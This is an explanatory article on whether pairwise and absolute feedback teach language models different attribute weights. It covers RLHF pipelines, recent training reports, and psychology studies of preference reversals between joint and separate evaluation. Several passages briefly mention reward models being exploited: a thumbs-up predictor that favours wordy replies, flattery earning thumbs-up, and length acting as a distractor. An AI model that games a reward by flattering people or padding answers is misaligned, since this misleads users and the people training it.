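# Do pairwise and absolute feedback teach AI models different values?

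## What are pairwise and absolute feedback, and how do they train a model?

Pairwise and absolute feedback are two ways of judging an AI language model's answers, and developers use both to train models. In pairwise feedback, a judge looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In absolute feedback, the judge gives a single answer a score, a grade, or a thumbs up or down. The judge may be a person or another language model.

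Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people sometimes favour one option when they see two side by side and the other when they see each alone, because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, an answer that earns four stars on its own could lose a direct comparison with one that earns two. The choice of format could then affect what the model learns. One format might train it to lean towards getting facts right, and the other towards sounding thorough.

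### From judgments to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to older work on both absolute and pairwise feedback. Some early researchers had people directly reward a learning system. From 2011, others used comparisons between behaviours. The name RLHF at first meant learning from comparisons only, but the survey also includes numerical scores and yes-or-no critiques.

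The four-step process starts with a model that can already follow instructions. The developer gives it a prompt and samples several answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random.

Human raters then judge the answers, or the developer prompts a language model to compare or score them. Such a model is called an AI judge, and training on its judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term comes from Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgments are consistent but have more of it.

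The third step turns judgments into a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. People cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually train a reward model. This is a language model modified to output a single number instead of predicting words. It learns from the collected judgments to predict how good a new answer would seem to the judges. Alternatively, developers can skip the reward model and have an AI judge evaluate answers during training.

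Then the developer optimises the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, the reward model or judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A simpler option is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers, returns the one with the highest reward and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning the model on those selected answers is called rejection sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

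### One prompt, two answers

In an invented example, a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Answer A correctly says, in one line, that it boils at about 70 °C because the air pressure is so low. Answer B is three friendly paragraphs that explain air pressure well and add advice on cooking at altitude, but it gives the boiling point as 85 °C.

In the pairwise format, a rater sees both answers on one screen. The answers give different temperatures, which gives the rater a reason to check. The rater then records only that A is better, not how much better it is or whether it is any good. The developer fits the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, the usual training objective for pairs, which matches the gap between the two answers' rewards to the rater's choice and so raises A's reward relative to B's.

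In the absolute format, different raters score A and B, so neither sees that the answers conflict. The rater with A might find it plausible but thin and give it 3 out of 5. The rater with B has no particular reason to doubt 85 °C and might give it a 5. The developer then trains the reward model to output a score near 3 for A and near 5 for B. Over many thousands of prompts, the pairwise model drifts towards terse correct answers, while the absolute model drifts towards long friendly ones.

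If both raters had known the boiling point, the two formats would have pushed the model in the same direction. The example doesn't show how often real raters disagree like this, which experiments would need to measure.

### Three things that go by the name "pairwise"

Researchers use "pairwise" and "pointwise" (their usual term for absolute) to describe how a developer collects labels, what loss the developer fits, and how the judge receives answers during training. A method can be pairwise in one of these senses and pointwise in another, as standard RLHF is.

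With pairwise feedback, raters compare two answers and the Bradley-Terry loss compares their scores, but the finished reward model takes a prompt and a single answer and returns one number. For example, the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, optimises the raw score that a reward model from the Skywork family gives to each answer by itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists that family as trained by pairwise ranking on 26 million preference pairs.

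Developers also go the other way and turn scores into pairs. Lambert describes how the builders of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI judgments, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, so the labels are ratings but the training is pairwise. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scoring two answers against the same rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria, shows which one wins, whereas a bare preference does not show which criteria either answer met. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the judge would have reached the same verdict with both answers in view. If seeing them together changes the verdict, a pair derived from separate scores cannot replace a direct comparison.

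Developers sometimes label pairs without comparing the individual answers. Lambert notes that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers labeled a large model's answers "better" and a much smaller model's answers "worse."

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which deals with long research-style answers, includes several ways of querying the judge during training. In one baseline, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. In another, it scores the answer on each item of a rubric. In a third, it compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, and an answer's reward is its win rate. With eight sampled answers, this takes 28 comparisons, while scoring each answer alone takes eight calls. An answer that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also uses win rates, but computes them separately for each rubric item, so a rubric does not by itself make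 feedback absolute. With one of the judge prompts in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge compares each new answer with a high-quality reference answer instead of with other new answers to the same prompt.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta fitted two reward models to the same annotators' comparisons. The pointwise model scores each reply independently, while the pairwise model takes in both replies and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning uses the pointwise scores, and both models help to evaluate the result. The chat model therefore trains on absolute scores, even though the annotators gave pairwise feedback.

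### Evaluation mode and evaluation scale

Psychologists distinguish between evaluation mode and evaluation scale. Goldstein and Einhorn drew this distinction in 1987, and *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) uses it. The mode is whether people see the options together (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). The scale is the kind of response the experimenter asks for, such as a choice, a rating or a price. The two can vary independently, which gives four ways to judge an AI answer.

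| | Choice or verdict | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers together (joint evaluation)** | Side-by-side choice: an annotator picks the more engaging of two replies, as at Meta (Nie and colleagues) | Side-by-side ratings: a judge reads two answers and gives each its own helpfulness score |
| **One answer at a time (separate evaluation)** | Lone accept or reject: a user gives one reply a thumbs up or down | Lone rating: a judge gives one answer a score from 0 to 10, as in a baseline of *Tournament-GRPO* |

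People who contrast pairwise with absolute feedback usually mean choosing between two answers shown side by side and rating one answer shown alone. These differ in both mode (whether answers are shown together or alone) and scale (whether the rater chooses or rates), so if the verdicts differ, we can't tell which difference caused it. To isolate the effect of mode, an experimenter has to compare ratings of answers shown side by side with ratings of answers shown alone. To isolate the effect of scale, the experimenter has to keep the answers side by side and change the question from "which is better?" to "how good is each?".

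The original psychology demonstration, from 1992, had the same problem, because people chose between two settlements of a dispute when they saw both but rated a settlement on a scale when they saw it alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, fixed this by asking people in every condition how much they would pay. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varied the two factors separately, with people either choosing between gambles or pricing them, in both modes. Preferences depended on the mode, whether people saw the options together or separately, and not on the scale. That is a good reason to take the mode seriously, though gambles are very different from paragraphs of text.

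Real feedback does not always fit neatly into one category. The reward model in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on stopping AI agents from leaking personal information, takes two answers together, marks each with a yes or no for leaks, and then gives the pair a preference score from −2 to +2. The leak labels look absolute, but the model produces them with both answers in its input. Many annotation screens record a comparison as a number, much like a rating, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

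Separate evaluation can also involve some comparison. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as a continuum, because a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones. A rater who scores two hundred answers in an afternoon surely compares some of them. An AI judge that receives each answer in a fresh prompt carries nothing over from the last one, so its evaluations are more separate than a human rater's usually are.

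### What "values" means for a trained model

In this question, "values" means the relative weight a model gives to qualities such as accuracy, completeness, length, confidence and warmth. It does not include moral and cultural values, and evidence about those should be labeled separately.

The idea is easiest to see as a sum. Suppose a judge's opinion of an answer behaves roughly like

score = (a × accuracy) + (c × completeness) + (w × warmth).

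The multipliers a, c and w are attribute weights. Each is how much the score changes when one quality increases by one unit and the others stay the same. Suppose answer A has one unit of accuracy and no warmth, answer B has one unit of warmth and no accuracy, and both are equally complete. Then A wins if and only if a is larger than w. Raters don't use a formula like this, but researchers can estimate such weights from a large set of verdicts or from a reward model's scores.

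The feedback format can change a model's values only if it changes the verdicts, the changed verdicts change the reward, and the changed reward changes how the trained model behaves. There are good reasons to expect some of the effect to be lost along the way.

Training a reward model on raters' verdicts loses information. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each reply pair, then trained a pointwise reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair. Training raised its accuracy from about 67% to 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but only from 59% to 60% on ordinary single-annotator labels. A modest shift in how raters weigh warmth against accuracy could easily be lost in that much noise. The model could still learn it, because a consistent shift adds up across many thousands of labels, while random disagreement tends to cancel out.

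Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the reward. In one experiment, the Meta team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chat model imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversations. A difference in tone between two trained models may therefore come from different prompts or starting models, which need to be ruled out before attributing it to the feedback format.

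### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons are still the standard training data. Lambert writes that training on rankings is common practice and that ratings often serve as extra information. When annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer, developers mostly keep only which answer won. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2's reward model but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

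Meta trains its chat characters with pairwise labels and a pointwise reward. The team filters the pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model doesn't learn to rely on them, which amounts to setting some attribute weights by hand. It also collects absolute feedback as users' thumbs, but uses the models that predict thumbs-up only to help rank candidate answers for rejection sampling, because Nie and colleagues judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the character asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor favours wordy replies over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. These are serious practical problems with thumbs, but they are weak evidence about absolute feedback in general, because the thumbs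 come from ordinary users who choose when to give them, while the comparisons come from trained annotators.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses side-by-side ratings. The judge reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. During RLHF it does this for every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. NVIDIA then adjusts the rewards for length and adds a bonus for good, concise answers.

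*Rufus-Air*, which scores each answer on its own, also applies a length penalty, but only to over-long answers whose raw score is positive. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. Which long answers escape the penalty therefore depends partly on where zero falls, which the comparisons don't determine.

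Since late 2024, rubrics have brought absolute scoring back into training, mainly for tasks where no program can check the answer. Pairwise judging is still used. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training coding agents, uses pairwise ranking as its main method, tries rubric grading as an alternative that takes fewer resources, and suggests combining them in future work.

Much less is public about the strongest commercial models. Lambert says Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI, but the balance of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is unknown. Even among open models, Lambert knows of none released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

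## Why do people reverse their preferences between joint and separate evaluation?

Psychologists found these reversals in studies, mostly of American college students, that asked about neighbours' disputes, job applicants and ice cream. They also developed an explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, that predicts which of two options should gain favour when people see both.

### The neighbours and the programmers

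Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over how to split either the money from selling a vacant lot between their houses or a tax bill on it. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. According to the 1999 review by Hsee and colleagues, 75% of people found the $600 settlement more acceptable when they compared the two, but 71% rated the equal split higher when they saw the settlements one at a time. Bazerman and colleagues concluded that people care more about how their payoff compares with someone else's when they judge a single outcome than when they choose between outcomes.

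In the 1996 programmer study, Hsee kept the scale constant by asking everyone to name a salary. The 112 participants, students at the University of Illinois at Chicago, imagined they owned a consulting firm and needed someone to write programs in a language called KY. They planned to pay between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. Both candidates had the same computer science degree. One had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade point average (GPA) of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had a GPA of 4.9.

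Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced programmer and $31,200 to the one with the high GPA. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced programmer or $32,700 to the one with the high GPA. Most of the change was in the average offer to the experienced programmer, which was $6,400 lower when students saw only that candidate, while the offer to the high-GPA candidate was only $1,500 higher.

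The experienced programmer went from $5,900 behind to $2,000 ahead, a swing very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the students truly preferred the experienced programmer when they compared the two side by side is weaker. If they had valued the two equally, a gap of about $2,000 would still have appeared about one time in ten.

### What makes a quality hard to evaluate

Hsee's explanation is that the students could judge a GPA but not a number of KY programs. The grades were from their own university, where a 4.9 is obviously excellent, but few of them could have known whether ten KY programs is a lot. After the students had named a salary for a single candidate, Hsee asked them to rate how clear an idea they had of how good each figure was, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The ratings averaged 3.7 for GPA and 2.1 for KY experience.

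A person can understand a number and still find it hard to evaluate. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller abroad who learns that a hotel room costs $50. The traveller knows what $50 is worth but not what rooms in that country usually cost, so can't tell whether the price is good. Someone who lives there can tell at once. Evaluability therefore depends on what the judge knows.

Suppose two business school applicants differ on one attribute, their score on the GMAT, an entrance exam. One scored 610 and the other 590. Anyone who sees both applicants and knows that higher scores are better will favour the one with 610. If each person sees only one applicant, the result depends on what they know about the exam. Hsee and colleagues describe three cases, each with its own evaluation function, a curve that relates the score to how good it seems.

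When judges have no information about the scores, the curve is flat. A judge who sees 610 can't tell whether it is good, and neither can a judge who sees 590, so on average judges rate both applicants as neutral.

If the judges know a neutral reference point, such as the average score, the curve is a step. Scores above the average seem good and scores below it seem bad. If the average is 500, both applicants look good and the judges barely distinguish them, but if it is 600, one looks good and the other bad.

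If people know the best and worst possible scores, their evaluation rises with every extra point. It rises faster when the range is narrow, so 20 points matter more on an exam where scores run from 550 to 650 than on one where they run from 400 to 800.

Hsee and colleagues checked this with 294 students, who rated a foreign applicant named Jane on her potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken an invented test, the Academic Potential Exam. Each student saw one of four scores for her, along with either no further information, the average score (1,250), or the worst and best scores (1,100 and 1,400).

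| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about the distribution rated the top score only 0.7 points higher than the bottom one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who knew the average, ratings jumped between 1,200 and 1,300 and barely changed on either side. Students who knew the range spread their ratings over more than five points. The curves don't match the theoretical ones exactly. Ratings from students who knew nothing about the distribution rose slightly with the score, perhaps because they guessed from other tests they had taken. Ratings from students who knew the range rose fastest in the middle, as if they had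 treated the midpoint as an average.

### From one quality to two

A reversal needs two attributes that pull in opposite directions, one hard to evaluate and one easy. As a simplification, suppose that a person's valuation of a programmer is f(programs) + g(GPA), where f and g are the evaluation functions for the two attributes. For students who see one candidate, f is nearly flat, so f(70) and f(10) are about equal and drop out of the comparison. The high-GPA candidate wins on g alone. Students who see both candidates can tell that 70 programs is far more than 10, so a gap opens between f(70) and f(10). The GPA gap changes much less, because students could already judge a GPA without help. The experienced programmer comes out ahead if

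f(70) − f(10) > g(4.9) − g(3.0).

Seeing both options together reverses a preference only if people care enough about the hard attribute, or the options differ enough on it, to outweigh the difference on the easy attribute. When a reversal happens, the option that is better on the hard attribute should win in joint evaluation, and the option that is better on the easy attribute should win in separate evaluation. A reliable reversal in the opposite direction would count against the hypothesis.

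Hsee and colleagues read the neighbour experiment the same way. Without a comparison, it is hard to say whether $600 is a good settlement, but anyone can see that the neighbour is getting more. They also describe an unpublished study by Lowenthal of imaginary elections, in which one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the candidate with more jobs when they saw both, but rated the one with the clean record higher when they saw each alone. Yes-or-no qualities like a conviction are often easy to judge in isolation, because people know there are only two possibilities and which is better.

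### Switching the reversal on and off

In 1996, Hsee twice changed how hard an attribute was to evaluate and checked whether the reversal appeared or disappeared. This is a stricter test than labeling one attribute hard and the other easy after the experiment is finished.

In one experiment, 98 students priced two televisions. One scored 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher numbers were better, so both attributes were hard to evaluate. They offered more for the clearer television whether they saw one set or both, though the difference was not statistically significant among those who saw only one. Then Hsee told them that the warranty score was a length in months, which made it easy to judge. Students who saw only one television now offered more if it had the longer warranty, while those who saw both still offered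 more for the one with the clearer picture.

The other experiment produced a reversal and then removed it. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD changers, players that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had distortion of 0.01%. Hsee told all the students that lower distortion meant better sound, but told only half of them that most CD changers have distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%.

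| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| **No range given:** seen together | $228 | $204 |
| **No range given:** seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| **Range given:** seen together | $222 | $186 |
| **Range given:** seen alone | $222 | $177 |

One sentence giving the range of distortion ratings eliminated the reversal, mainly by showing students that the 20-disc player had poor sound. Students who saw that player alone offered $79 less for it once they knew that 0.01% was near the worst end of the range. Offers for the 5-disc player rose by only $10. Even with the range, students found distortion harder to judge than disc capacity (2.5 against 3.2 on the four-point scale), so the reversal can disappear without the two attributes being equally easy to judge.

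This is the best evidence for the evaluability hypothesis, because nothing changed except what people knew. Random error also can't easily explain it, since error wouldn't normally produce an effect that appears and disappears in the predicted direction.

The fourth experiment in the 1996 paper asked 116 students to price two second-hand music dictionaries, a like-new copy with 10,000 entries and a copy with a torn cover and 20,000 entries. In this and the other three experiments, the *change* between joint and separate evaluation was clearly significant, but one half of the reversal, either the preference side by side or the preference alone, fell short of the usual 5% threshold. The results show that evaluation mode shifts how much people value each option, but they are less conclusive on whether it fully reverses a preference.

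### When less looks better

Each option in those experiments had some advantage. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) tested pairs in which one option was simply worth more.

In one study, 69 students imagined being on a beach in Chicago and wanting ice cream. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which left it underfilled. Another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose over the top. Students who saw only one serving would pay $1.66 for the 8 ounces or $2.26 for the 7 ounces. Students who saw both would pay $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7 ounces. Another group of students saw life-sized drawings without any measurements, in which the larger serving exactly filled its cup. Their prices also reversed between separate and joint evaluation.

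In another study, 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. With 31 intact pieces, a buyer of the larger set could throw away the broken ones and still have more. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the smaller or $23.25 for the larger. Students who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger.

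In a third experiment, 83 students imagined getting a going-away present from a friend. Some imagined a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50, and others a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500. No student saw both presents. Those who got the scarf rated their friend as more generous, by 5.63 to 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The attribute that should matter in these cases (ounces, intact pieces, dollars) is hard to judge by itself, so people make an easier comparison with whatever reference is available, such as the cup, the full set or the shop's price range. Hsee points out that the people who overvalued the smaller option didn't know about the larger one, so nobody knowingly chose less. He expects that people in the ice cream business, who know what 7 or 8 ounces is worth, would be less likely to make this mistake, and that it would probably disappear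 if both cups were overfilled.

People can also judge an option against its whole category. Hsee and colleagues describe a study by Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade that used two problems, multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in Asian coral reefs. People who saw the problems separately thought the fishing was more important, while people who saw both thought the cancer was. The explanation is that people who see only one problem compare it with others of its kind, so myeloma seems minor next to other human diseases and cyanide fishing seems serious next to other ecological problems.

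### Do the results hold up?

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the programmer study with 896 Americans recruited online. They preregistered the study and raised the salaries to modern levels, on a scale with steps of $10,000. Among people who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with the high GPA again offered more, by 0.46 standard deviations, about a third of the original effect. People who saw both candidates offered them practically the same salary (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations), so the high-GPA candidate's advantage disappeared but did not reverse.

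As in 1996, almost all of the change was in the offers to the experienced programmer, which rose by about nine-tenths of a step when people saw both candidates together. Offers to the other candidate hardly changed. Wong and Feldman suggest that tastes in job candidates may have changed since 1996, or that a 5-point GPA scale may have confused people used to a 4-point one.

*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) did the same with 403 people for the scarf, ice cream and dinnerware studies. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

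| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone: scarf giver seems more generous | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Seen alone: 7 ounces priced above 8 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Seen alone: smaller dinnerware set priced higher | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Seen together: 8 ounces priced above 7 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Seen together: larger dinnerware set priced higher | 0.37 | 0.09 |

People do overvalue the smaller option when they judge each option alone. In both replications, the evidence for this was stronger than the evidence that comparing the options corrects it. Joint evaluation sometimes only makes people indifferent, and for the dinnerware, the corrected preference was too small to distinguish from zero. For feedback on AI answers, a change in attribute weights is therefore a safer expectation than a wholesale change of winners.

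### Other explanations

People may combine information differently in the two modes. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (Weaver and Garcia, 2018) reports four studies in which people averaged the parts of an option when they saw it alone and added them up when they saw it next to another. In one study, law professors judged candidates for a faculty job. Adding mid-tier publications to a CV with a top-tier one made a candidate look worse when judged alone but better when compared with another candidate.

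Suppose a top publication is worth 9 points and a mid-tier one 5. A CV with one top publication averages 9. Adding two mid-tier ones lowers the average to 6.3 but raises the total from 9 to 19. The dinnerware result follows the same pattern, since broken saucers lower the average quality of a set without reducing the number of usable pieces.

The law professors' behavior is hard to explain with the simplest version of the evaluability hypothesis. They presumably knew how good each journal was, yet they still marked candidates down for extra work, so familiarity with the individual items evidently isn't enough to prevent the effect. The two accounts overlap, however, because Weaver and Garcia attributed the difference to people using different reference points in joint and separate evaluation.

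A change in reference points can also make both options seem better or worse. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and Leclerc, who argue that people compare a lone product with the average product of its kind, but compare two products mainly with each other. Two better-than-average products therefore look less attractive side by side than alone. For example, a holiday in Paris seems wonderful until people are also offered Hawaii and notice that Paris has no beach. Two worse-than-average products look more attractive side by side, because each has some merit that the other lacks. Both valuations can move while the order of the two stays the same, so this is not a joint-separate reversal. Hsee and colleagues say that differences in evaluability don't explain it.

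Some reversals may come from a conflict between what people want and what they think they should do. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed in 1998 that people follow their wants more in separate evaluation, where they have more leeway, and their sense of what they should do more in joint evaluation. In the neighbour experiment, Bazerman and colleagues classed equal treatment as the "want" and the larger payoff as the "should". Hsee and colleagues accept that this could explain the results on money and fairness. They object that it is often impossible to tell beforehand which attribute is which (is a high GPA a want or a should?) and that the theory doesn't explain why a sentence about harmonic distortion would eliminate a reversal.

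The reversal may also be purely arithmetical, a possibility Hsee mentions for the neighbour experiment. People may value each amount from zero in separate evaluation but value the difference directly in joint evaluation. If each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, the two methods give different answers. Suppose the value of an amount is its square root. Then $600 is worth 24.5 and $500 is worth 22.4, a gap of about 2, but the $100 difference taken by itself is worth 10. The extra money counts for more in joint evaluation even though nobody has learned anything about what makes a good settlement.

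Lu and Hsee (2018), in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, list other possible explanations, including an "option as information" model, in which the options are evidence about what is normal. An employer who sees candidates with 10 and 70 programs learns something about how much experience applicants tend to have, and can sensibly revise their opinion of both. On this view the reversal isn't necessarily irrational, because people in the two conditions have different information. The CD changer result fits this account as well as it fits Hsee's, since telling people the range gives them what they would otherwise have to infer from the second player.

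Lu and Hsee also list a dual-process model, which distinguishes quick, intuitive judgment from slower deliberation. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews research that gives this model some support: in joint evaluation, people take longer and rely less on feeling and more on quantities. It also notes that the attribute people can judge in isolation is often qualitative, while the one that needs a comparison is almost always numerical.

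Direct measurements of evaluability don't always match the theory. In an experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people judged how much help several charitable projects needed. When they saw the projects together, they rated the one farthest from its fundraising goal as needier than the one closest to its goal (5.92 to 4.70). When they saw each project separately, the difference was small enough to be chance (5.84 to 5.59). But when asked how easy it was to judge each project's need, people found only the project closest to its goal easier to judge in the comparison. The other two, including the one farthest from its goal, showed no detectable difference. People may not be good at reporting what they find easy to judge, or something besides evaluability may have affected their ratings of need.

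### General evaluability theory

In 2010 Hsee and Zhang broadened the hypothesis in *General Evaluability Theory* to explain when people respond to differences in something they care about, such as income, petrol prices or room temperature. As Lu and Hsee summarise it, this depends jointly on the evaluation mode, how much the person knows about the attribute, and whether sensitivity to it is inherent or learned. Sensitivity to room temperature is inherent, for example, whereas people have to learn what counts as low distortion in a CD changer. Evaluation mode should therefore make the most difference for learned attributes that the judge knows little about.

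The theory also covers cases with no reversal, such as scope neglect, in which people respond weakly to the size of a problem. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* uses the term "evaluability bias" for the underlying tendency to weight an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate, even when people would consider other things more relevant on reflection.

### Older reversals between choosing and pricing

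Psychologists had been studying another kind of preference reversal for two decades before the neighbour experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. In each pair, the P bet had a higher probability of winning and the $ bet had a bigger prize. An invented example is a 90% chance of $4 against a 30% chance of $13. People first chose a bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Many who had chosen the P bet priced the $ bet higher. In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found that patrons of a Las Vegas casino also used different strategies for choosing and pricing.

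The usual explanation is that the response scale affects how people weigh a bet's attributes. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. If they don't adjust far enough, they overprice the bet with the big prize. Later psychologists generalised this as the compatibility principle. Under this principle, people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as their response, so a prize in dollars counts for more when they answer with a price in dollars.

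But people in those experiments chose between two bets and priced bets one at a time, so the type of response changed along with the number of bets they considered. Computer-based experiments in *Cognitive Processes in Preference Reversals* found that people often compare options directly when choosing, but tend to consider them one at a time when pricing or rating. Birnbaum (1992) notes a study by Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce in which reversals decreased when the researchers inferred each bet's value from people's choices instead of asking them to name a price.

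In the gamble study from *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people favoured riskier gambles when they judged them one at a time and safer ones when they judged them in pairs, whichever kind of response they gave. The classic reversal disappeared when the evaluation mode, single or paired, stayed the same. This suggests that much of what researchers had attributed to pricing could have come from judging each gamble alone.

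Scale does matter in other experiments. Hsee and colleagues describe one by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic with two candidates for an engineering job. One scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people who were asked to choose picked the candidate with the better technical score. Other people were given a matching task, in which they saw the same pair with one score missing and filled in a value that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied a preference for the candidate with the better human relations score. Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect, meaning that the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching.

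Prominence can't easily account for joint-separate reversals. People see both options whether they are matching or choosing, so the evaluation mode doesn't change. Giving people the distortion range in the CD changer experiment removed a reversal without making sound quality any more or less important. And the larger serving of ice cream was just more ice cream, so it didn't involve a trade-off between a prominent attribute and a lesser one.

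A study by Nowlis and Simonson, also in the 1999 review, most closely matches the comparison between choosing and rating AI answers on one screen. Shoppers saw several products together and either chose one or rated how likely they were to buy each. Those who chose favoured a cheap Goldstar microwave at $139, while those who rated favoured a Panasonic at $179. Telling people the range of microwave prices didn't weaken the effect. Hsee and colleagues attribute this to most people already knowing roughly what a microwave costs. The gamble study found no effect of scale but this one did, so its effect probably depends on the options and on the particular responses people are asked to give. Evidence for the effect of mode comes from a wider range of material.

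## Which qualities of an AI answer should each format favour in theory?

If people rate AI answers the way Hsee's students priced programmers and CD changers, pairwise feedback should give more weight than absolute feedback to qualities that are hard to judge in a single answer, and less to qualities that are easy to judge. The effect on a trained model depends on which qualities are hard to judge and who is judging them.

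### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose answers have only two qualities, one that is easy to judge from a single answer (e) and one that is hard to judge that way (h), and raters care equally about both. Raters who see one answer notice all of e but only a fifth of h, so they score the answer e + 0.2h. Raters who see the answers together notice both qualities fully, so they score each answer e + h.

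| Answer | e | h | Score alone | Score in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 7 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 5.8 | 9 |
| R | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The order reverses. A reward model fitted to the separate scores recovers the formula that produced them, with a weight of 1 on e and 0.2 on h. Best-of-three selection with that reward picks R, which has no h.

In the comparisons, P beats Q, Q beats R and P beats R. P has 3 more points of h than Q and 2 fewer of e, so it wins only if h's weight is more than two thirds of e's. Q beats R only if h's weight is more than three quarters of e's. The verdicts alone don't narrow the weights any further, so anything more precise has to be inferred from how often raters disagree. If the scores are on the Bradley-Terry model's own scale, an answer wins about 73% of the time when it is one point better and about 88% when it is two points better. When raters'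 choices split in those proportions, the fitted reward gives e and h equal weight, and best-of-three selection returns P.

Converting the separate scores into pairs wouldn't restore h's weight. The pairs would rank R above Q and Q above P, which is possible only if h has less than two thirds of e's weight. No single set of weights fits both orders.

The complete reversal depends on how much weight h loses when answers are rated separately. If h kept four fifths of its weight instead of one fifth, the answers would score 8.6, 8.2 and 8, and P would win in both formats. A reward model trained on those scores would still give h a fifth less weight than raters think it deserves.

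### Why the theory doesn't say which format is better

Suppose h is accuracy. Then P is the most accurate answer, and comparison helps raters notice this main strength, which they would otherwise have overlooked. Now suppose h is length, and raters respond to it despite instructions to judge only quality. Length is then a distractor feature, meaning it is irrelevant to the stated criterion but still sways the judge. R is now the best answer, but P wins the comparison because it is long. A confident tone would have the same effect if raters noticed it mainly by contrast.

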